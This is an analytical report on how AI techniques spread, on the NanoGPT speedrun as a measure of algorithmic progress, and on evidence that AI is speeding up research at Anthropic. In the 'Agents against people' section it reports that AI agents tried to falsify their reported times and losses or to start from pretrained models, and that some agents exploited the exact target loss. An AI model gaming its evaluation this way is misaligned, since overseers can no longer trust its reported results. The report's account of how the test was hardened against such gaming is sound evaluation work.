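Distillation is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's savings in calculation and memory, or for its models' ability to reason. The savings come from the models' design, so training on another model's answers could not have produced them. OpenAI hid the reasoning that o1 wrote before each answer, so DeepSeek could not have trained on it directly. To test whether a model needs examples of reasoning, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3's base version without any, rewarding it for correct final answers. R1-Zero's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

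Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index has come from the United States. A company that depended on distillation would always trail the models it copied, but a company short of chips would also trail, so this record can't separate the two explanations. They would be easier to tell apart if the leading companies stopped offering their best models to the public, because the gap should then widen for a company that distils and barely change for one that only lacks chips.

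### From o1 to everyone else

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. In this kind of training, a model tries many problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. OpenAI published the results and the general idea but not the method. The release dates of other companies' versions give a rough measure of how fast the technique spread.

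| Date | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek, R1-Lite preview | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba, QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, with weights and method; Moonshot, Kimi k1.5 | 130 |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI, Grok 3 | 158 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |
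| 10 June 2025 | Mistral, Magistral | 271 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5, with reasoning for all ChatGPT users | 329 |

At least six other companies had a reasoning model within five and a half months, and ordinary users had one by default within eleven months. Copying became faster after DeepSeek published its method. Within days, Jiayi Pan and other Berkeley researchers reproduced the basic effect in a small model on an arithmetic game for less than $30.

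These dates overstate how fast the idea travelled. DeepSeek could hardly have built a working preview from scratch in 69 days, and Moonshot published a similar method on the same day as R1, so several groups were probably working on it already. Google, xAI and Anthropic must also have started before they could read DeepSeek's paper. In September they learned that the approach worked, which may have been the most useful information.

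The idea was also older than o1. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI researchers were excited about an internal project called Q*, which later became o1. Counting from that report, the method stayed mostly secret for about ten months, and an open recipe appeared after fourteen. Edwin Mansfield found similar delays in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), which asked 100 American companies how soon rivals learned of their work. Rivals typically knew of a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. AI companies do not seem to keep secrets much worse than the chemical and machinery makers of the 1980s, but AI changes more in a year than those industries did.

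Leads in performance have become shorter since GPT-4, which held first place on Epoch AI's index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The longest lead since then has been o1's, at just over three months. The median leader has held first place for about seven weeks, and the leader has changed 17 times. Epoch AI earlier estimated that open models were three months behind on average, compared with four in 2026, so there is little sign that they are catching up.

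The gap in months also depends on how fast the frontier advances, so it can shrink or grow even if companies' ability to copy each other stays the same. The 2026 average of four months corresponds to eight points on the index. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that pace eight points would take nearly seven months. The most likely reason for the difference is that the frontier moved faster in 2026.

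### What happens when scientists can't talk

Company release dates can't show whether faster communication produces more progress, because other things were changing too. Two episodes in the history of science come closer to an experiment.

Bitnet was an early computer network that let universities exchange messages and files. American universities joined at different times during the 1980s. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008) used electrical engineering journal papers from 270 universities to compare pairs in which both had joined with pairs in which one or both had not. Because they looked at changes within each pair, lasting differences between universities could not produce the result. Joining raised the chance of collaboration between two universities by about 40% on average. Middle-ranked universities gained the most, especially those near a top-ranked one. The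 study is good evidence about collaboration, although some universities may have joined because they were already planning to work together. It is only indirect evidence about progress, because a jointly written paper is not necessarily a better one.

The First World War had the opposite effect. Scientists in the Allied countries and those in Germany and its allies lost access to each other's journals and conferences in 1914, and an Allied boycott kept them apart until the mid-1920s. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared scientists in fields whose most cited prewar research came from abroad with scientists in fields whose leading research was done at home. The first group published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer of the new scientific terms that later appeared in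 patents. The fall was twice as large for scientists who had depended on the most cited 1% of research as for those who had depended on the top 3%.

War disrupts science in many ways, but the comparison removes the effects that were the same for all of a country's scientists. The boycott limited scientists' access to ideas but not to their laboratories, whereas the export controls limited DeepSeek's access to chips but not to published papers. If access to the best few per cent of research matters as much as this study implies, it is less surprising that a company short of chips stayed within months of the frontier. The study also implies that the controls would have hurt DeepSeek more if the best methods had been secret.

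### Adoption lags for methods and for chips

A method counts as progress only once a useful model uses it. The table shows how long after publication each method first appeared in a prominent model from a major developer.

| Method | Published | Prominent use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | Google's BERT, October 2018 | 16 months |
| Multi-query attention (one shared cache list) | November 2019 | Google's PaLM, April 2022 | 29 months |
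| Chinchilla's balance of size and text | March 2022 | Meta's LLaMA, February 2023 | 11 months |
| Grouped-query attention (a few shared lists) | May 2023 | Meta's Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 months |
| Muon | December 2024 | Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek's recipe for reasoning | January 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3, April 2025 | 3 months |

The lags seem to be getting shorter, but the list consists of methods that succeeded and became famous, so it favours those that were adopted quickly. It leaves out ideas that waited for decades, such as convolutional networks. Of the listed methods, multi-query attention waited longest, until models were large enough to require it.

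Buyers adopt new chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, about as quickly as ideas spread. The long delay comes earlier, in design and manufacturing, and better communication can't remove it. Buyers can benefit from a chip without understanding it, unless the software is missing. Huawei's chips show how much the software matters. DeepSeek released versions of six of its main software tools for them on 30 September 2026, more than three years after it started training models on Nvidia's chips. No leading model has yet been trained mostly on Huawei hardware.

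Faster communication could drive both fields only if it kept raising their growth rates. Algorithms improve threefold a year, so cutting the industry's adoption lag from twelve months to four would give a one-time gain, making models about 2.1 times as efficient. Removing the last four months would give a further 1.44-fold gain, and then no lag would remain. Chips improve by 49% a year, so cutting their lag by eight months would give only a 1.3-fold gain.

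Sharing also prevents duplication, which could have a larger effect. If five equal companies kept everything secret, each would have to repeat the others' work, and the field would advance little faster than one company alone. In the research equation, full sharing could multiply useful effort by as much as five. But this too would be a one-time boost, after which growth would slowly return to its old rate. Leading companies have also shared less since OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's design in 2023.

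The arrival of computer networks is the best place to look for such a step in both fields at once. Bitnet and then the internet connected both the electrical engineers who design chips and the computer scientists who write algorithms. Yet transistor counts kept doubling every two years throughout, and progress on exact serial algorithms had already peaked in the 1970s. Chip makers were working toward a fixed target, so faster communication may have let them meet it with fewer researchers, a gain that wouldn't appear in transistor counts.

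## The NanoGPT speedrun: progress on fixed hardware

DeepSeek had fewer chips than its rivals, but its training compute still grew. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that the researcher Keller Jordan founded in 2024, keeps the hardware fixed. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2. The record goes to whoever is fastest to reach a loss of 3.28 on unseen text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Contestants may change the network's design, the training procedure and the code, but not the data or the target. Faster records therefore can't come from better chips or larger training runs.

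### The record since 2024

The speedrun started from code by Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes to run. According to a copy of the record list on Ecosyste.ms, the same run took 90 minutes on eight A100s, the previous generation of Nvidia's chips, so one generation of hardware halved the time. Contestants then cut the 45-minute time 33-fold in under two years without changing chips.

| Date | Record | Event |
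|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | Karpathy's code |
| October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon, a new training rule |
| 19 November 2024 | about 5 min | Record 12, a faster software library |
| January 2025 | about 3 min | Record 20 |
| July 2025 | about 3 min | End of a long pause |
| About October 2025 | 2 min 20 s | A 20% fall in three months |
| March 2026 | 85.6 s | Record 78 |
| April 2026 | about 82 s | Record 82 |

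The first 20 records cut training time by about 13% each on average, and the next 62 by about 1.3% each. Since January 2025, training speed has grown about 1.9-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 1.6 times the recent growth rate of chips' performance per dollar, which is within Hanson's factor of two, although the contest's hardware did not change.

Progress paused in 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists many optimisations that contestants had already applied by then, and many of the later ones had not appeared outside the contest. The machine was the same before and after July, so the new pace must have come from the contestants, their ideas and perhaps their spending on experiments.

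### Two of the changes

Muon came out of the contest itself. It is an optimiser, the rule that decides how to adjust a network's parameters after each batch of text. The adjustments to a table of parameters form a table too, and they are usually strong in a few directions and weak in the rest, so the network learns a few things quickly and most things slowly. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal. One version repeatedly replaces each strength x with

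2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵

A strength of 1 stays at 1, while a strength of 0.1 rises to 0.20, 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and then 1.00 over five rounds. The program doesn't need to calculate the individual strengths, because it can apply the formula to the whole table with matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

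A smaller gain came from an idea in the U-Net, a 2015 image-processing network. Contestants added connections that carry the output of early layers directly to late ones, so the layers between don't have to preserve it. This cut the training time by 8%, from 7.8 to 7.2 minutes, and later records built on it.

### Where the ideas came from

By April 2026, 38 people had contributed, and the top ten accounted for 90% of the total speed-up. In an earlier note, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by where the main idea came from. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas they adapted made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented made it 1.6 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, the ideas taken directly supplied more than half of the 31-fold gain up to that point. Record 12, for example, consisted mostly of switching to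 a newly released attention library and cut training time by 30%.

Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, used a new invention, compared with a third of those set after January 2025. The fast early progress therefore came largely from applying several years of other people's research to an old baseline. Much of that research had used far more compute than the contest allows, so fixing the hardware doesn't isolate the contest from growth in compute elsewhere.

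### Checking the 700-fold estimate

Cunningham and colleagues state that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The figure appears to come from co-author Parker Whitfill, whose 707-fold estimate METR cites. Contest records up to March 2026 account for a factor of 31, which leaves a factor of about 23 for the years before the contest.

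The estimate compares running times on the same hardware, so it includes gains from methods that need fewer operations (FLOP) and from methods that run the same operations faster. Examples of the second kind are 16-bit number formats and FlashAttention, a way of comparing tokens that moves less data around the chip. Whitfill and Hans Gundlach both find that the number of operations needed fell 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. Faster running would then account for the remaining factor of 17 to 26. On a logarithmic scale, the reduction in operations accounts for only about half of the 700-fold gain.

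Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a much smaller contribution from faster running. GPT-2 cost up to $50,000 to train in 2019, and Karpathy matched it for $672 in 2024. Gundlach attributes a factor of ten to cheaper hardware and a factor of three to fewer operations, which leaves a factor of a little over two for everything else. He warns that the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four. Within the speedrun, he estimates that faster running contributed only 1.1-fold. His total for 2019 to 2026 is about 75-fold.

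The 600-fold fall in the cost of Karpathy's nanochat allows a rough check on these estimates. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many of nanochat's improvements came from the speedrun. If cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of six to ten, software, including better data, accounts for 60 to 100, which is much closer to 75 than to 700. The larger number may still be right for the running time of one small model on a modern chip, since old code leaves many of that chip's features unused, but it is a poor guide to how much software has cut the cost of training.

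The 700-fold estimate leaves out abilities beyond predicting text and gains that appear only at large scale. Gundlach thinks that counting better data, and better use of it, would raise the contest's gains from about 30-fold to about 300-fold. He bases this mainly on anecdotal accounts of how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

### What a 1% gain costs

In July, METR (2026) estimated how much work the records had taken. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six records, which took 142 hours and produced a combined gain of 9.8%. It also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion, then multiplied those estimates by 1.58 because they were too low for the six records. This gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. Up to April 2026, the whole contest had taken about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000.

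These numbers are rough. The 95% interval for the correction runs from 1.07 to 2.62, so the cost of 1% could be anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900. One contributor also reported about 500 hours of thinking and talking over the year, which METR did not count. That adds about 28 hours to each of his 18 records, more than the 24 hours the average record took according to the interviews.

Labour cost far more than compute. The same contributor spent about $3,000 on chips for all 18 records, or $170 per record, compared with roughly $3,600 of labour per record at METR's wage. Most contestants experiment on a single chip and use the full machine only for final tests. One of the two told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

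However, each experiment became much cheaper as the record time fell. A 45-minute run uses six chip-hours and an 82-second run uses 0.18, so the same money now buys 33 times as many runs. Contestants need the extra runs because, as with Stockfish, smaller gains take more tests to confirm. If the noise stays the same, confirming a 1.3% gain takes about 100 times as many runs as confirming a 13% gain. Faster training therefore offset part of the cost of the extra testing needed for further progress.

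METR found that the cost of a 1% gain stayed roughly constant while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In the research equation, this would put φ near 1, meaning no diminishing returns. METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range. The early history is also evidence against this, because a 1% gain cost only about $200 before record 19, when contestants could still borrow most of their ideas from elsewhere.

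### Agents against people

METR then tested how far AI agents could improve the record without human help. It compared them with people using an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an agent would make more progress than a person and above which it would make less.

Six models each started from record 78 and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Experiments ran on 32 H100s and made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR re-ran every promising result at least 40 times, because an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by luck. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the re-runs. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's rate, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000, and the horizon depends heavily on that rate.

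| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The contest's maintainer said he would accept about 70% of the agents' ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected changes that only exploited the exact target loss, such as freezing part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of it. He called most of the agents' changes "fiddling with knobs", but he particularly liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training text.

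METR also had to prevent cheating and copying. In early versions of the test, agents tried to report false times or losses, or to start from an already trained model, so METR moved timing and scoring into files the agents could not edit. It discarded earlier runs that began from record 12, because the models knew later records. Opus 4.7, for example, had written that it would "apply known speedrun improvements". When METR asked about records after 78, none of the models knew them.

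### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty of METR explain why an agent might beat a person on a small budget but lose on a large one. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree, where an agent picks faster than a person but reaches only the low apples, while a person can slowly reach all of them.

Let q be the share of improvements within the agent's reach, x the spending on people and y the spending on agents. Each picker finds a steady fraction of whatever it can reach and nobody has found yet, at rate h for people and a for agents. The share still unfound is

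q · e^(−hx − ay) + (1 − q) · e^(−hx)

The first term covers the easy improvements, which both can find, and the second covers the hard ones, which only people can find.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements of equal value and agents can reach 30 of them. Agents find easy improvements ten times as fast as people do, with rates per $1,000 of a = 0.1 for agents and h = 0.01 for people. The table gives the number of improvements found.

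| Budget | Agents only | People only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 19 | 10 | 19 |
| $20,000 | 26 | 18 | 27 |
| $40,000 | 29 | 33 | 40 |
| $80,000 | 30 | 55 | 60 |

The first $10,000 spent on agents finds 19 improvements and the second finds 7. People overtake agents at about $34,000, which is the expenditure horizon in this example. But it pays to switch much earlier, when another dollar spent on people would find as much as another dollar spent on agents. This happens at

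y = (1/a) · ln[q(a − h) / ((1 − q)h)]

or about $13,500 here. After that, the whole remaining budget should go to people.

In this model, running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain, because the first run has already found improvements that the second would otherwise find. An agent gives progress a one-time boost, and afterward people make progress at the same percentage rate as before. A stronger agent, with a higher q, gives another boost. The usual assumption is instead that AI multiplies research effort, which keeps progress faster for as long as researchers use it.

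The model assumes that the agent works alone, that compute never runs short, and that human discoveries don't create new easy improvements. The last assumption is doubtful because an invention like Muon comes with many settings to tune, and agents are good at tuning.

### Later tests with agents

In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect had agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 work for two weeks on a separate track of the contest. This track counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used 14,000 chip-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990. When the company told them to try only new ideas, they could not improve the baseline. They also needed new human records to keep advancing. This fits the apple-picking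 model if each human discovery puts more fruit within reach.

*NanoGPT-Bench*, a test by the company Intology, found that coding agents recovered 9.3% of the progress people had made and spent most of their compute on tuning settings.

Newer models do much better. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models on the optimiser track in August 2026, without internet access. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of that gap, Opus 4.8 closed 39%, Opus 5 closed 54%, and Claude Fable 5 closed 82% after nearly nine days. METR measured its horizons with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so they are probably far too low for current models.

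In the August study, almost all the models had similar ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. The best models ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests, removed changes that no longer helped, and went back to failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Weaker models sometimes rejected a good idea because of a bug in their own code. An improvement that an agent can think of may therefore still be out of its reach because it can't confirm that the improvement works. Some of the ideas may also have come from papers in the models' training data.

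BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* describes an automated system that cut the main-track record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. At METR's rate, people would have needed about $7,000 of labour for a gain of that size.

### Do the gains carry over to large models?

Muon has worked in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's V4, and is now part of PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks. PyTorch offers both the original method of setting the size of Muon's adjustments and one developed by Moonshot. Moonshot's method lets developers keep settings they had tuned for an older optimiser.

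Other changes probably work only on small models, as Jordan has said of some of them. Gundlach found slightly larger gains at 124 million parameters than at 1.5 billion, which is a thousandth of the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. He suspects that some of the changes are tricks for one model size, such as a finely tuned learning rate. None of the changes showed an advantage that grew strongly with scale, as the transformer's advantage over older networks did.

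Contestants may also have fitted their methods to this one target. Gundlach's laboratory experiments imply a 2.9-fold efficiency gain from 2019 to 2023, while the contest's history implies a 6.8-fold gain. He attributes part of the difference to such fitting, although his experiments may have missed some innovations. The measured time also includes start-up and data loading, which matter more as runs get shorter. He therefore recommends measuring operations and training text instead of seconds.

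## Anthropic and OpenAI: research with AI doing part of the work

The speedrun agents worked on a tiny model with a clear score. The companies that build such agents also use them on their own unreleased models, where the work is less clearly defined and the results are mostly secret. Before 2025, staff and compute at these companies grew steadily together, which made their effects hard to separate. In 2025 and 2026, research labour grew much faster than the companies could hire researchers, because AI systems began to do part of the work.

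### How much of the work AI does

According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed code instead of writing it.

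In September, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The steep rise is better evidence than the exact level, because the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and the level depends on which work they rate as led by Claude.

OpenAI reported in its July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That is a doubling about every four weeks, close to the monthly doubling Epoch AI found in OpenAI researchers' use of agents. The share must have started at 1% or less, because it can't exceed 100%. The agents use the same scarce chips as the experiments they are meant to speed up. If the share rose from 0.1% to 10%, for example, a tenth of the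 research chips would now be unavailable for experiments.

### Why code overstates research

Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code per engineer for the second quarter of 2026. In *When AI builds itself*, the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The extra code may also just mean more tests of ideas that are no better than before.

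Coding is also only part of research. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If every project needs the two in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only free the coding time for the other work, so research and useful code would at most double. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that extra code can partly replace the other work, or that much of the extra code adds little.

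Thomas Kwa explored the first possibility in a July note for METR (2026), though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. If code and other work are hard to substitute for each other (σ = 0.5), an eightfold rise in code means agents must have made coding about 23 times as fast. If they are easy to substitute (σ = 2), a fivefold speed-up is enough. The table extends the calculation to each researcher's total output, assuming that researchers originally spent half their week coding, that they divide their time sensibly and that all the code is useful.

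| σ between coding and other work | Research output if code rises 8-fold | Research output if code rises 45-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7× | 3.7× |
| 1 | 2.8× | 6.7× |
| 2 | 2.9× | 12× |

An eightfold rise in code implies nearly the same gain in research for any value of σ. At 45-fold, the gain depends almost entirely on σ, so the newer, larger figure is less useful for estimating it. The calculation also leaves out the time spent waiting for experiments to run, so progress would rise by less than researchers' output.

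### What METR saw

The main evidence about results is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees between 12 August and 29 October, and METR interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

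METR's team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, metrics from the main stages of training, the training compute used in each, staffing data, employee surveys and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so it relied on Anthropic's test scores.

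METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose where a redaction mattered to a conclusion, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can therefore partly check the benchmark analysis, but not the evidence METR relied on most.

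### The estimate of twice the old pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic let METR publish one part of the evidence, a trend in AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

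Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the pace of progress. METR dated each one by the day most employees could use it, which puts it on the same timeline as the public models. The later internal models don't fit the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then returned to its usual pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue for that view. Adding the later internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had given with an earlier model.

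The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a rather slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster.

A further check that included models from all developers found an acceleration of only 1.4-fold. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains and make the true acceleration smaller than 1.9-fold. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case Anthropic's own trend would be the better guide to real ability.

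All these figures concern tasks with clear answers, the kind AI systems learn most easily, so the doubling may not extend to open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace by October 2026. If the pace doubled, then without AI Anthropic would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments when each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

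The acceleration seems to have started for reasons other than AI. METR judged that such factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic interviewed the people behind an earlier jump in its models' abilities and credited the gains it could identify to human research.

Progress can also speed up without research automation. Epoch AI studied four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently caused by the arrival of reasoning models. So when a trend changes during heavy use of agents, the timing alone is weak evidence that the agents caused the change. METR had better evidence than the timing, but Anthropic redacted it.

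### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under the July 2026 version, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*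 (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed of current ones. Since the policy counts expected progress, Anthropic could reach this conclusion without accepting that AI had already doubled its pace. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, had read METR's report as showing that the company had already crossed the threshold.

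### From faster models to faster researchers

To double the pace of progress, AI must make researchers much more than twice as fast, because their work is only one of several inputs to progress. Cotra works backwards from the pace of progress through those inputs.

Suppose larger training runs and better algorithms each used to add one unit of growth in effective compute a year. If the total doubles to four units while training compute grows at the same rate, algorithms must add three units, so they must improve three times as fast. Cotra thinks a factor of 2.5 to 3 is reasonable, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

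Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and can replace each other moderately well (σ = 1), the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labour required keeps rising. Cotra estimates that it now takes about ten times as much.

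The answer depends heavily on how much compute matters. Spending at AI companies suggests that compute accounts for about two thirds of the weight in research. If so, the required labour rises with the cube instead of the square, to between 8 and 27 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Increases that large would make it less plausible that AI labour alone produced the doubling.

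Cotra stresses that a tenfold gain in this sense means each researcher works ten times as fast, as if they had ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results.

### What researchers say about their own speed

Her estimate is close to what Anthropic's employees believe. In informal Slack polls in October, staff voted with emoji reactions and said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

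Earlier surveys gave much lower figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, and about 4 times among Anthropic staff who had used Claude Mythos Preview. To compare these answers with METR's estimate, the table uses a formula in which software progress grows in proportion to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and assumes that training compute and algorithms contributed equally to past progress.

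| Survey | Reported gain in personal speed | Overall progress, if the answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers, METR | 1.4–2× | 1.1–1.2× |
| Anthropic staff, Claude Mythos Preview | about 4× | 1.6× |
| Anthropic staff, October poll | about 12× | 2.5× |

Personal gains of 4 to 12 times are therefore consistent with METR's range of 1.3 to 3, which includes a twofold overall pace. The surveys may still be inaccurate. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's previous research had also found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks for basic details, such as the wording of the question and how long people spent answering.

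People may also be answering about the tasks they now choose to do. Someone who finishes a two-day task in an hour will report a large gain, even if nobody would have bothered with that task before. Their speed on their old mix of work would have risen by less.

### Compute grew at the same time

AI labour can't account for all of the gains, because Anthropic was also buying far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute had been growing about fourfold a year.

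But growth in compute doesn't by itself explain why progress sped up. Compute was already growing at about this rate before October 2025, and the old pace of progress reflected that. For progress to speed up, some input has to rise above its earlier trend. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

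Most research compute goes to experiments, not to training the released models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong reason to give them more chips, because their extra ideas are of little use without tests. He uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, the same one used in the table above. If labour and research compute both rise by the same factor above trend, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. METR's figure is 80%, and 55% of that is 44%. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share falls below half.

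Public information doesn't show whether Anthropic's research compute rose above trend. Total spending shows no clear break, but it includes the chips that serve customers, so the company could have shifted spending toward research without changing the total. It had more money to spend. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

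The size of AI's contribution also depends on what counts as one. If Anthropic bought more research chips only because agents had made them more useful, AI was a cause of the purchase, and METR's 80% could still be right in that sense. But Tadepalli's division is the relevant one for predicting the effect of a limit on research compute, because the agents would then have fewer experiments to work with.

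### Choosing experiments

Labour can make up for scarce compute if better thinking gets more out of each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* by separating the choice of experiments from the programming. The person or model under test describes an experiment in words. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The cycle repeats until the run has used 40 hours of chip time or lasted 120 hours in total.

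The eight tasks include choosing training text for a language model and protecting a model against hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and banned AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results. The human benchmark on each task was the best attempt among about three experts, since the 24 were spread over eight tasks.

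The score, or multiplier, is the chip time the expert needs to reach a result divided by the chip time the model needs to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. In Greenblatt's formula, 2.3 times the experimental compute makes software progress about 45% faster. For a company with few chips, a model this good at choosing experiments is a partial substitute for buying more.

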